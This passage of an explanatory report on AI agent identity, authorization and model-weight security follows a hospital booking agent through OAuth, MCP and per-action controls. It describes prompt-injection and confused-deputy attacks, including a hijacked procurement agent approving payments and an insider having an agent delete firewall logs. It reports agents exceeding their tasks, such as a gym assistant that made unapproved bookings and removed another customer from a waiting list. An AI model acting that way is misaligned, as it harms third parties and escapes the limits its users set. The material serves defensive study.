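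The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) describes the same practice elsewhere. Its members reported private equity firms whose AI assistants read email and shared files under partners' logins, and insurers whose agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. These are anecdotes, but *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures consistent with them. Only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as separate identities, and 45.6% ran them on shared API keys.

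### Delegation with OAuth

OAuth lets the cardiologist give an agent limited access without giving it a password. It relies on an authorization server, the system that asks for the user's approval and issues tokens. A typical delegation works like this:

1. The agent creates a random secret. It sends the cardiologist's browser to the authorization server with the agent's own ID, a hash of the secret, and the permissions it wants, which OAuth calls *scopes*.
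2. The cardiologist logs in to that server with a hardware key. The agent never handles the login.
3. The server lists what the agent is asking for, and the cardiologist approves or refuses.
4. The server sends the browser back to the agent with a single-use code.
5. The agent sends the server the code and the secret. The server hashes the secret and compares the result with the hash from step 1, so a thief who intercepts only the code can't use it.
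6. The server issues an access token. It may add a refresh token, which the agent can later swap for a new access token without the cardiologist being present.
7. The agent sends the access token with each request to the booking system.

The hospital can now withdraw the agent's access without affecting the cardiologist's login. But these steps cover one application reaching one service, and the hospital uses two applications in sequence. The cardiologist logs in to the ward software, which passes the finished letter to the agent. If the ward software also passes on its own token, the booking system will record the cardiologist and the ward software, and the agent will again be missing from the record.

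### A token that names both the doctor and the agent

*Token exchange*, an extension of OAuth, fixes this. The agent sends the authorization server the cardiologist's token along with a credential of its own, such as a SPIFFE certificate. The server checks both and issues a new token for the booking system. Its contents might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "hospital-login",
  "sub": "cardiologist-4821",
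  "act": { "sub": "discharge-agent" },
  "aud": "booking-system",
  "scope": "slots.read appointments.create",
  "iat": 1796133600,
  "exp": 1796133900,
  "jti": "7f3c91"
}
```

Real tokens usually have web addresses in the "iss" and "aud" fields. The authorization server signs the whole document.

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| iss | The server that issued the token |
| sub | The person whose authority the agent is using |
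| act | The agent making the request (the "actor") |
| aud | The only system that should accept the token |
| scope | What the agent may do: see free slots and create appointments |
| iat, exp | When the token starts and stops working, in seconds since the start of 1970 (here 14:00 to 14:05 on 1 December 2026) |
| jti | A unique identifier, which investigators can look for in the logs |

The booking system can now record "discharge-agent for cardiologist 4821". It should also refuse the cancellation, because the token doesn't include permission to cancel, even though the cardiologist has that permission.

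The server must check that this agent may act for this cardiologist. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) warns that, without this check, a program could combine a valid user token with an unrelated agent's credential and get a token that overstates the agent's authority. Anyone who steals the token can also replay it for five minutes unless the hospital adds proof of possession, such as DPoP.

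The name "discharge-agent" doesn't identify the agent's system prompt or model. If an engineer changes either, the agent may behave quite differently under the same name. The OpenID Foundation says current systems have no standard way to represent that difference. The hospital can partly compensate by logging the model version and a hash of the prompt with each booking.

### How the Model Context Protocol uses OAuth

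Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to software and data. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that developers download MCP's software development kits more than 400 million times a month. An *MCP server* offers tools, such as one that finds a free appointment, and an *MCP client* inside the agent's software calls them.

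The rules for access are in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification. If the hospital put an MCP server in front of its booking system, a first connection would go as follows:

1. The client calls the MCP server without a token. The server refuses, and its reply tells the client where to find a document naming the right authorization server.
2. The client looks up that authorization server and identifies itself, ideally with a web address where the server can read a description of the client.
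3. The cardiologist logs in and approves the request, as in ordinary OAuth. The client must state which MCP server the token is for.
4. The client checks that the reply came from the authorization server it chose, if the reply names its sender.
5. The MCP server accepts the token only if the authorization server issued it for that MCP server.

One agent may use dozens of MCP servers with different authorization servers. Without the check in step 4, a malicious authorization server could trick the client into sending it a code that the hospital's server had issued. Authorization servers don't yet have to include their identifier in the reply, but the specification's developers expect to require it in a future version.

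The specification also forbids an MCP server from passing the client's token to another system. If the booking server needs the patient's record, it must get a separate token for the records system. This prevents a common confused-deputy mistake, in which the records system accepts a token that the cardiologist approved only for booking.

Authorization is still optional in MCP, and its OAuth rules don't apply to servers that run on the user's own computer and communicate directly with the client. These servers get their credentials from the computer's settings, where people often leave long-lived keys.

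Otsuka and colleagues object that an agent that has logged in to an MCP server can use every tool on it. The July specification partly addresses this by letting a server refuse a particular operation until the client gets a token with an extra scope. But the client is supposed to request its old scopes along with the new one, so an agent that runs for weeks may accumulate permissions. The authorization server's operator also decides how that server works internally, so an MCP token may or may not name the agent separately from the doctor.

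### Approval fatigue and other bad habits

Each user normally has to approve each new MCP server on a separate screen. If 500 clinicians use an agent that connects to six servers, they will face 3,000 approval screens in total before the agent can start work for all of them. According to InfoQ (2026), organisations complained about these repeated prompts.

NIST warns about them too. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked for comments on a possible NIST project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents. The request drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project was still being planned in November and is meant to produce a practice guide based on working examples.

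In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* used those comments to describe five bad habits.

| Habit | What it might look like at the hospital | NIST's suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shared credentials | The agent uses the cardiologist's password | Give the agent its own identity, linked to the user's |
| Long-lived keys | A booking key sits in a settings file for a year | Issue short-lived tokens for one system |
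| Broad access | The agent can read every patient's record | Grant narrow permissions that suit the task |
| Local user accounts | A programming agent runs under an engineer's account on a laptop | Run the agent in a restricted container |
| Too many approval prompts | A clinician approves every booking | Approve a plan of action in advance |

Short-lived tokens don't help if people extend their lifetimes. Members of the OpenID Foundation group had seen companies store agent tokens that lasted four months, and they recommend lifetimes of minutes for most tasks. They also reported that identity teams were getting days rather than months to connect new agents, which helps explain why so many teams reuse an existing key.

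Running agents under local accounts may be the hardest habit to break, because many developers prefer to work on their own machines. An agent running under a developer's account can read the developer's files and use any website where they are logged in. A container limits this access, but each folder the developer shares with the agent weakens the protection.

NIST compares excessive approval prompts to push-notification attacks on logins. It also warns about an MCP feature called *elicitation*, which lets a server ask the user for more information in the middle of a task. This is useful for asking which clinic the patient prefers, but a server could also use it to ask for the user's password. MCP's developers tell people not to use elicitation for sensitive information, but a malicious server can ignore that guidance.

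### Moving approval to the employer

The identity assertion grant that Parecki and colleagues specify removes most of the approval screens. Suppose the hospital keeps its rota in another company's software, which the cardiologist opens through the hospital's single sign-on. When the agent needs the rota, its software sends proof that the cardiologist has logged in to the hospital's login service. The login service checks the administrator's rules and signs a short statement addressed to the rota company's authorization server. That server checks the signature, applies its own rules and issues an access token.

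InfoQ reports that an MCP extension built on this grant is now stable and that its adopters include Anthropic, Microsoft and the login company Okta. Atlassian, which makes project management software, offers the extension in a private beta. After checking the customer's statement, Atlassian still issues its own tokens with its own limits, so the customer's administrator can't grant more access than Atlassian allows.

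The approval screens did give each clinician a chance to say no. With central approval, one mistaken rule could connect an agent to all 500 clinicians' accounts without any of them noticing. Trying the rule on a small group first would limit the damage.

Central control makes it easier to remove access. Model Context Protocol documentation says that revoking an employee's access at the login service takes effect immediately across all clients. This is true for new tokens, but a token already issued may keep working until it expires, which takes 24 hours in an example from Parecki and colleagues.

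The grant also doesn't fully solve the logging problem. It identifies the user and the application, but Parecki and colleagues leave how to name the agent to future extensions, and they warn that an application's identity is no substitute for the agent's. If one application runs several agents, the log may not show which one acted.

### Standards still in progress

Transaction tokens are meant for requests that pass through many programs inside one organisation. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes a service that swaps an incoming access token for a signed token covering a single transaction. The signed token lasts minutes or less and records who started the request and what it is for. An intruder who takes over one program in the chain can't change a detail in the token, such as a patient number, without invalidating the signature.

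The basic design for transaction tokens narrows authority once, at the start, and every later program receives the same token. NIST hopes, however, that the tokens will help narrow authority each time one program or agent delegates to another. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (2026), a draft by Raut, would add separate fields for the agent and for whoever started its work.

WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) working group that builds on the same ideas as SPIFFE. It has adopted *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a guide to combining workload identity with OAuth. One technique involved is a token with proof of possession, similar to DPoP.

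The hospital can't control whether a patient gives a personal AI assistant the password to its booking site, and it would have little chance of telling the assistant from the patient. To address this, the FIDO Alliance is looking at authenticators that link agents to their users. NIST observes that people will keep sharing passwords unless the safe method is also easy.

| Proposal | What it adds | Status in late 2026 |
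|---|---|---|
| Identity assertion grant (Parecki and colleagues) | Approval by the employer's login service | IETF working-group draft, already in use through MCP |
| Transaction tokens (Tulshibagwale and colleagues) | A short-lived record of one request inside one organisation | Working group has reached consensus; due to go to the IETF's steering group in December |
| Transaction tokens for agents (Raut) | Names for the agent and whoever started its work | One person's draft, not adopted by a working group |
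| WIMSE guide for agents (Kasselman and colleagues) | Advice on using existing standards together | Adopted by the working group, still a draft |
| FIDO authenticators for agents (NIST) | A link between a consumer's agent and its user | Early work |

### Extend the old standards or replace them?

Most of these proposals extend OAuth. Kasselman and colleagues, who include engineers from Amazon, OpenAI and Okta, set out to apply existing standards "rather than defining new protocols". Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, argues that agents don't need a fundamentally new identity model. Companies have run background jobs with OAuth for years, and agents mainly make long-running access more common. Extending OAuth is also practical because many organisations already have the servers and the staff to run them.

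Otsuka and colleagues disagree, arguing that OAuth assumes a person who is present to give consent and a single hand-over from one application to one service. An agent may act hours after its user has left, then pass part of the work to another agent. Developers who apply the OAuth model to agents end up copying the user's token or handing out a broad API key. Otsuka and colleagues want designers to start again from first principles.

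An agent's identity could be built on a *decentralised identifier*, a name whose owner proves control of it with a private key, without relying on a central login service. Other parties can issue signed credentials about that name, for example to certify that it belongs to an agent run by a particular hospital. Otsuka and colleagues describe a scheme that includes a hash of the model's parameters in the identifier's public record, so changing the model invalidates the identity. That would address the weakness of a name like "discharge-agent", which can stay the same when the model changes, but an attacker can still mislead an unchanged model through its prompt.

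The objection about an absent user is the weaker one. Refresh tokens already let a program work after its user has left, and Otsuka and colleagues describe an OpenID method that sends an approval request to the user's phone. They fairly object that people couldn't keep up with the requests, but a decentralised system that asked for approval as often would have the same problem.

Their objection about repeated hand-overs is stronger, and people who want to keep OAuth share it. The OpenID Foundation describes a request that passes from a person through three agents to a service, which may see only the last agent. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) solves part of this problem by repeating the same token exchange each time a request enters another organisation. In August, the document was in the final editing queue before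 publication as a Proposed Standard.

Other proposals would put stronger evidence inside OAuth. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) would include in the token a cryptographically verifiable record of every hand-over. *Identity Continuation Assertion for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a short-lived token that carries forward evidence of earlier hand-overs, so the user doesn't have to log in again. Both are early drafts, but they show that a cryptographic delegation chain doesn't require abandoning OAuth.

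### Three agents in two organisations

Suppose a discharge letter includes a request for a heart scan at an outside imaging company. The hospital's discharge agent reads the letter and asks the hospital's referral agent to arrange the scan. The referral agent contacts the imaging company's scheduling agent, which books a slot. If something goes wrong, an auditor should be able to find out whose letter started the process, which agents handled the request, and whether any of them gained extra authority along the way.

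With existing standards, the request would need four exchanges:

1. The discharge agent exchanges the cardiologist's token for one that the referral agent will accept. It covers only a request for a scan.
2. The referral agent exchanges that token for a signed statement from the hospital's authorization server, addressed to the imaging company's server.
3. The imaging company's server checks the statement and issues a token for calling the scheduling agent.
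4. The scheduling agent exchanges that for a token that the company's booking database will accept.

This works if the two organisations have already agreed to trust each other's servers, which is reasonable for regular partners. Token exchange allows one "act" field inside another, so the tokens could list all three agents. But the imaging company has to rely on the hospital's server to identify the agents on the hospital's side, and an intruder who controlled that server could invent the whole history.

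A chain of cryptographically signed statements reduces that risk. The hospital signs a statement authorizing the holder of the discharge agent's key to request one heart scan for patient 3307 before 17:00. The discharge agent signs a statement passing that authority to the holder of the referral agent's key, and the referral agent signs another for the holder of the scheduling agent's key. The booking database checks all three signatures and confirms that no statement grants more authority than the one before it. An intruder who stole only the hospital's signing key could start a false chain, but couldn't forge the real discharge agent's signature.

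The chain still requires the two organisations to agree on whom to trust. A decentralised identifier can show that the same key signed two messages, but not that the key's owner is a hospital entitled to order scans. The imaging company would need a credential from someone it already trusts, such as a health regulator. The two organisations would also have to use the same terms for permissions. If the hospital writes "request scan" and the imaging company writes "create order", a computer can't tell which is broader. The OAuth version has this problem too.

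Signed chains have their own problems. The imaging company would learn the names of the hospital's internal agents, and perhaps the cardiologist's name. The hospital would need a way to cancel a statement before it expired. After a move to post-quantum signatures, the chain could also be too large for a request header. Three ML-DSA-44 signatures take 7,260 bytes, or 9,680 when encoded as text, and many web servers by default reject a request header longer than about 8,000 bytes. The agents could put the chain in the body of the request instead.

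Neither approach would detect the change if hostile text in the letter had replaced the heart scan with a whole-body scan before the discharge agent read it.

For a regular partner, the hospital can reasonably use OAuth now and add signed chains if they become a finished standard. It could also put a random request number in every token and have both organisations log it. An investigator could then match the two logs without the imaging company needing the cardiologist's name. Chains and portable credentials would be more useful for agents that meet without a prior agreement, such as a patient's own assistant shopping around for a scan. Booth and colleagues left external agents from untrusted sources out of NIST's first project, so that guide won't cover how a hospital should deal with them.

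## How can an agent's permissions be kept to its task?

An agent with a valid identity can still do damage. The booking system can use the discharge agent's token to check which agent is making a request and for which cardiologist, but not whether the request is a sensible way to carry out the letter's instructions.

An ordinary booking program follows steps that a programmer chose, but an agent receives a goal and chooses the steps itself. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that different routes to the same goal may use different data and have different effects. Suppose a letter asks for a follow-up within two weeks and the clinic is full. The agent could offer a later date, ask a secretary for help, or move another patient to free a slot. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) gives a similar example of an assistant that deletes events to make room in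 a calendar.

Agents can act outside their task even without an attacker. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a review of 39 papers, cites measurements in which agents took harmless-looking actions outside their task at rates of up to 17.1%. Prompt injection adds to the problem.

### The procurement agent

In May 2026, six cyber agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It describes a confused deputy scenario in which an organisation sets up an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid interruptions, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. Other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent's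 output.

An attacker then breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses. The attacker has no permission to approve payments, but the agent does. The attacker uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs show a trusted agent doing its usual work, so nobody notices for some time.

The real agent sent every request, so a stronger login wouldn't have helped. The payment system needed to check something besides the agent's name, such as whether a person had signed a matching purchase order. The organisation could also have used one agent to read suppliers' messages and another to prepare payments, and checked whatever passed between them.

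In the agencies' other example, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The insider isn't allowed to delete logs, but the agent is, so it deletes them. The usual remedy is to let the agent do only what both it and the person asking are allowed to do. That would have stopped the insider, but it doesn't help when hostile text reaches an agent working for someone who has the necessary rights, as the discharge agent does for a cardiologist.

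### Three ways to judge one request

Suppose the agent is working on a letter about patient 3307. The letter includes a pasted referral that mentions patient 5120, who has the same cardiologist. The agent confuses the two patients and asks the booking system to give patient 5120 a cardiology appointment at 10:00 on 9 December.

*Role-based* access control attaches permissions to a role, such as "booking agent". *Attribute-based* control applies rules to facts about the requester, the thing requested and the circumstances. *Per-action* authorization compares the exact operation, including its parameter values, with the agent's task.

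| Method | What the booking system checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Role-based | Booking agents may create appointments | Allowed |
| Attribute-based | The cardiologist treats this patient, and the clinic is open then | Allowed |
| Per-action | The letter is about patient 3307 and asks for one cardiology follow-up | Refused |

An attribute-based rule could catch the mistake too, if the hospital made "patient in the current letter" one of the attributes. With either method, the patient number that the booking system checks the request against has to come from a source the agent can't influence. The ward software can send it directly from the record the clinician has open. If the model extracts the number from the letter instead, the same mistake could make both the request and the number it's checked against wrong.

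Roles are still useful as an outer limit on an agent's permissions. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan observes that companies typically give an agent every tool its role might ever need, and proposes narrowing access within the role to what the current task needs. The agent then can't misuse credentials for other tasks, because it doesn't hold them.

The hospital should also limit the data that a permitted request returns. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists the amount of data returned to the model among the things least privilege should cover. The booking agent needs the free appointment times, but not the names of patients who have booked the others.

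### Where and when to check

The hospital could write "book only for the patient in the letter" in the system prompt. This is worth doing, but hostile text in the letter could cause the model to ignore it. A check outside the model applies the same rule whatever the model has read. It belongs at the tool, or in a small program like the one in front of the hospital's booking system.

Developers can't assume that their software already limits an agent's permissions to its task. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) describes an audit of agent frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build agents. The frameworks could restrict which tools an agent had, but by default they didn't authorize each call. Unless the developer adds that check, an agent allowed to make a booking for one person can make bookings for anyone else too.

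Listing permitted actions is safer than listing forbidden ones. In one study that Rashidi reviews, researchers collected 1,709 lists of blocked commands from GitHub and used a model to look for ways around them. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the type of workaround. The checking program also has to cover every route to the tool. If the agent can open the booking website in a browser where a clinician is logged in, it can bypass the program.

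A permission also goes out of date if the hospital checks it only when the agent starts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a support-desk agent with this flaw. An attacker takes over a scheduling component, and the agent keeps relying on stored "allow" decisions for account functions that should need a new check each time. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend a central service that decides on each request as it arrives.

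Checking each call isn't enough if the permission lasts too long. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorizing each call from keeping to least privilege over a permission's whole life. Suppose the agent books patient 3307's appointment at 14:03 but may keep booking for that patient until 17:00. Any extra appointments it books for the patient before then will pass the check. PORTICO, one remedy Rashidi describes, withdraws a permission as soon as the agent finishes the subtask that needed it.

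### Progent, MiniScope and AC4A

Researchers have built many systems that enforce such limits. Three of them, Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), MiniScope (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) and AC4A (Sharma and Grossman), differ in what they control. The attack figures below come from AgentDojo and ASB, two benchmarks that give agents everyday tasks and plant attackers' instructions in the data the agents read.

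| System | What a rule covers | Successful attacks, without and with the system | Proper tasks completed | What it has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A tool and the values sent to it | AgentDojo: 39.9% and 1.0%; ASB: 70.3% and 3.9% | About the same with and without | The user's request, and whoever approves wider rules |
| MiniScope | A group of operations, taken from OAuth scopes | Not reported | Not reported | The tools' documentation, and the user's approvals |
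| AC4A | A resource, such as one month of a calendar | Not reported (case studies only) | Not reported | The application's account of what each call touches |

A Progent rule for the hospital might allow the "create appointment" tool only if the patient is 3307 and the clinic is cardiology. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. A model writes the first rules from the user's request, before the agent reads any outside data, and proposes changes as the agent gathers more information.

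Hostile text could influence those later proposals, so a conventional logic program compares the old and new rules. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P′* takes effect automatically only when *A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*, meaning it allows nothing new. Limiting the appointment to two free slots passes this test, but adding patient 5120 would allow new calls, so somebody has to approve it.

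Shi and colleagues' main results understate the protection, because they simulated a careless user who approved every expansion of the agent's permissions. When a careful person reviewed the rules, no attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of the rule updates on AgentDojo needed approval. Most of the protection came from the initial rules, which cut the attack success rate to 2.5% even without updates.

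Those tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. With the newer Claude Sonnet 4, only 6.8% of the attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it. Progent still stopped more than nine in ten of the attacks that would have succeeded, but there were far fewer of these than with GPT-4o.

For Progent, Shi and colleagues assume that the user's request is free of hostile text. The hospital would have trouble meeting this condition because the discharge agent's request is a letter that may contain a pasted referral. It would have to generate the first rules from fields the clinician fills in, such as the patient number and type of follow-up. Progent also can't prevent harm from actions its rules allow, such as when hostile text leads the agent to pick the worse of two permitted slots. Shi and colleagues left two such attacks out of their AgentDojo tests.

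MiniScope works out the smallest set of OAuth scopes an agent needs to carry out its plan, asks the user to approve any the agent doesn't yet have, and checks each call against those scopes. The agent never holds the user's real credentials, because MiniScope adds them to a call only after it passes this check.

Finding the smallest set is harder than it sounds, since several scopes may cover the same operation. Suppose the agent needs to see free slots and create an appointment. One scope covers the first task and allows three operations, a second covers the other task and allows four different ones, and a third covers both and allows five. Choosing the narrowest scope for each task would allow seven operations, when the third scope alone would do with five. MiniScope solves this as an optimisation problem:

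minimise Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ

Here *x*ᵥ is 1 if MiniScope selects scope *v* and 0 if it doesn't, and the cost is the number of operations the scope allows. The selected scopes must cover every call in the plan.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope, which selects the smallest set of permissions for a task, on invented requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack. It added 1–6% to the running time. Leading commercial models asked to do the same job chose the smallest set only 70–83% of the time. MiniScope also exposed excessive permissions in existing products. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connection requested access to 50 operations when its tools needed 32, and the extra ones included deleting emails.

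However, MiniScope would have allowed the booking for patient 5120, because the scope for creating appointments doesn't mention a patient. Counting operations is also a crude measure of danger. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether there is only one best answer. One set of scopes might let the agent read every clinic's rota, while another might let it edit just one clinic's, and the number of operations doesn't show which is safer.

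*Beyond OAuth* (2026) addresses the missing patient number with PAuth, a system that authorizes the specific operation a task implies, including its values. On AgentDojo and a separate deployment, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every hostile call. *Authorization Architectures* cautions that a task's wording can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may include more than the user intended.

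AC4A attaches permissions to the data or object itself. In Sharma and Grossman's flight-booking example, the user lets the agent read the calendar for June 2026. AC4A blocks the agent from reading July or adding an event on 29 June. The user then lets the agent book one particular flight, but AC4A refuses access to the credit card until the user permits that too. The same permissions apply in a browser, where AC4A covers the forbidden parts of a page before the agent sees it.

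The hospital could use AC4A to permit one action, "create", on one patient's cardiology appointments. This works only if the booking software correctly reports which patient each call affects, since AC4A can't verify that. Someone also has to update the browser controls whenever a page's layout changes, and anything unlabelled stays visible. Permissions last until someone removes them, so the agent could book patient 3307 a second time.

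### Problems that remain

Zhou and Zhang explain in their November 2026 survey why combining these systems wouldn't be enough. One reason is that a system can grant exactly the permissions a plan needs even when the plan is needlessly intrusive. The discharge agent might plan to read patient 3307's whole record to find out which clinic to book, although the letter already names it. MiniScope would then work out the smallest set of permissions for reading the whole record. Zhou and Zhang want agents to look first for an adequate plan that fits the permissions they already have, and to ask for more only if they find none.

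Restrictions can also disappear between systems. The hospital may approve "one cardiology appointment for patient 3307", but the token in the earlier delegation example carries only the scope "appointments.create". The booking system can check that token correctly and still accept a booking for patient 5120. Either the token has to include the patient number, or the checking program has to enforce the restriction to that patient.

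A source can be reliable about facts without having authority to change permissions. An agent can look up the cardiology clinic's number in the staff directory, but if a referral includes a request for a copy of the letter, sending it would be a new disclosure that someone with the right to approve it has to consider. Progent's approval step helps with this, but agents often summarise what they read, and a summary may not preserve who approved what.

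Retries can cause duplicate actions even when every permission is correct. Suppose the agent requests the 10:00 slot, gets no reply, and requests 11:00 instead. If the first request did go through, patient 3307 now has two appointments. Ordinary software avoids this by giving both attempts the same identifier, so the server can recognise the repeat. An agent may change the details when it tries again, which makes the two requests look unrelated. The hospital's checking program could assign one identifier to each follow-up in a letter and refuse a second booking until it has confirmed the outcome of the first. Withdrawing the agent's permission at that point would block another attempt, but wouldn't cancel a request the server had already received.

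Benchmarks such as AgentDojo are likely to miss many of these faults, because an agent can complete a task properly while holding far more access than it needs, without visible harm in that run. Zhou and Zhang propose tests that also examine unused permissions and introduce timeouts and withdrawn approvals. *Authorization Architectures* adds that researchers should measure how often a system blocks legitimate work and how much effort it requires from users. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope's users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were.

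### Low-risk tasks only?

The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Read strictly, this advice rules out the hospital's agent, because discharge letters contain medical details.

The agencies have good reasons for caution. Progent's failure rate is 1.0%, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attack that fails once will often fail again, but an attacker can also learn from the failures. Most organisations also don't have anything like Progent in place.

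The case for wider use rests partly on the same guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, which recommends giving agents more access and independence in stages, issuing credentials only when an agent needs them, and requiring a person's approval for actions that are costly or hard to reverse. These measures would hardly be worth the effort for agents that could do no harm. An agent that can only book one appointment for a named patient has little power, even if the letter it reads is sensitive, as long as it can't send the letter anywhere. A secretary can correct a wrong booking before the day of the appointment.

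An incident in Australia supports judging agents by what they can access. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) summarised an ABC News report from 10 August about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant made unapproved changes in the gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal.

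Most people would call booking a gym class low-risk and non-sensitive, so the agencies' rule would probably have allowed it. A per-action rule that limited the assistant to booking for its own user, within the permitted dates, would have blocked both actions if every request had been checked. Human approval might also have worked, but only if the user had seen the removal before it happened. The directorate's advice after the incident included having a person review an agent's actions, particularly those that may affect other users.

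Limits on the assistant protect the gym's other customers only if the assistant's owner sets them. The gym could have protected everyone by having its server refuse any request from one customer to change another's place on a waiting list. The hospital faces the same risk on its public booking site, where patients may use assistants the hospital knows nothing about. Its server has to check whose appointment it is before changing it, whether the request comes from a person or an agent.

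## Who should be able to read or copy a model's weights?

The hospital's booking server can refuse an assistant's request because each request has to go through the server. Someone who has copied the hospital's model can keep running it on their own computers, where the hospital can't cut off their access or log what they do. A stolen API key also lets a thief use a model, but only until the provider cancels the key.

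Permission to use a model should be separate from permission to read or copy its weights, which very few people need. An engineer testing the model, for example, needs its answers to a few thousand test letters, and the model server can provide those without letting the engineer read the weights.

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. According to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. RAND also counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly, citing leaks at Meta and the French company Mistral.

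### RAND's five security levels

Much of the later work on protecting weights uses the security levels in RAND's report. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Some are ordinary, such as using a leaked password or attacking outdated software. Others are rare, such as planting a job candidate or staging an armed break-in. The experts estimated how likely each of five classes of attacker was to succeed with each method, and RAND matched a security level to each class.

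| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of one operation | Some of what it adds for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Access only for relevant staff, and a log of who used it |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, hardware keys for login |
| SL3 | Crime groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | A few central copies that nobody can read directly |
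| SL4 | Most state operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Outgoing limits built into hardware, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Complete isolation, or special hardware that cannot output the weights |

RAND puts insiders in the same class as crime groups because defending against either takes a comparable investment, though some of the measures differ. Each security level (SL) includes everything required at the levels below it. RAND also recommends two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each of which should hold even if all the others fail.

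RAND says the levels are a rough guide, not a standard. Strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. Encrypting a disk, for example, doesn't stop a bribed administrator. The hospital could reasonably aim for SL2 and add SL3's insider protections, because its model may have memorised patients' letters.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

Every copy of the weights has to be guarded, so the hospital should start by finding them all. Researchers often copy a model to a spare server for an experiment and then forget about the copy. At SL3, RAND allows a small number of centrally managed copies, and employees can't make more. The machines that hold these copies can't be used for less secure work.

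Sometimes an organisation does need another copy, for example to open a second data centre. RAND's rules could work like this:

1. An engineer asks for a copy, naming the model version, the destination and the reason.
2. The access system checks that the engineer is one of the few people who may ask. RAND suggests at most 20 people with the power to make copies.
3. Several people approve this particular copy, including a senior one such as the head of security.
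4. The system grants a permission that expires within hours.
5. A copying program moves the encrypted file, so the engineer never handles it.
6. The system adds the new copy to the inventory and records who approved it.

Step 4 matters because nobody at SL3 keeps permanent access. A thief who takes over the engineer's account in March can't use a permission granted in January.

At least two people must also approve any change to the code that guards the weights. Otherwise, an engineer who isn't allowed to export the model could edit the export program to skip the permission check. The rule has to cover emergency overrides too, because many systems for managing code let an administrator force a change through.

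Approval by two people protects against one dishonest employee. It is weaker against an intruder who has taken over two laptops and can propose a change from one and approve it from the other. At SL4, RAND addresses this by delaying changes, for example by at least 24 hours, so that other staff have a chance to see them. A small hospital team may find the delay easier to arrange than a large pool of approvers.

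### Interfaces that return only answers

Most people who work with a model can use a program that loads the weights and returns results. For ordinary use, the program accepts and returns text. RAND describes a version with two functions for researchers who fine-tune models. One runs the researcher's input through the model and returns the result from its final layer. The other takes corrections to that result and calculates the corresponding corrections to the input. With these, the researcher can train extra components around the model without reading the weights.

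A program that lets researchers work with a model without copying its weights has to do more than leave out a "download" button. If a function returns even one weight, a script can call it a trillion times and copy them all. Letting researchers choose their own measure of error is also risky, because they could choose measures that reveal the weights.

RAND accepts two alternatives for work that needs more freedom. Researchers can run any code on a server that sends out very little data, or work in an isolated room with no network connection, where nobody may bring in or take out a storage device. Many popular tools for debugging and for interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) fit none of these arrangements because they need full access to the weights.

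### How long a theft takes

Limiting outgoing data works however the attacker got in. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its network. This defence suits weights better than passwords, which fit in one message, because a leading model may fill a terabyte (10¹² bytes).

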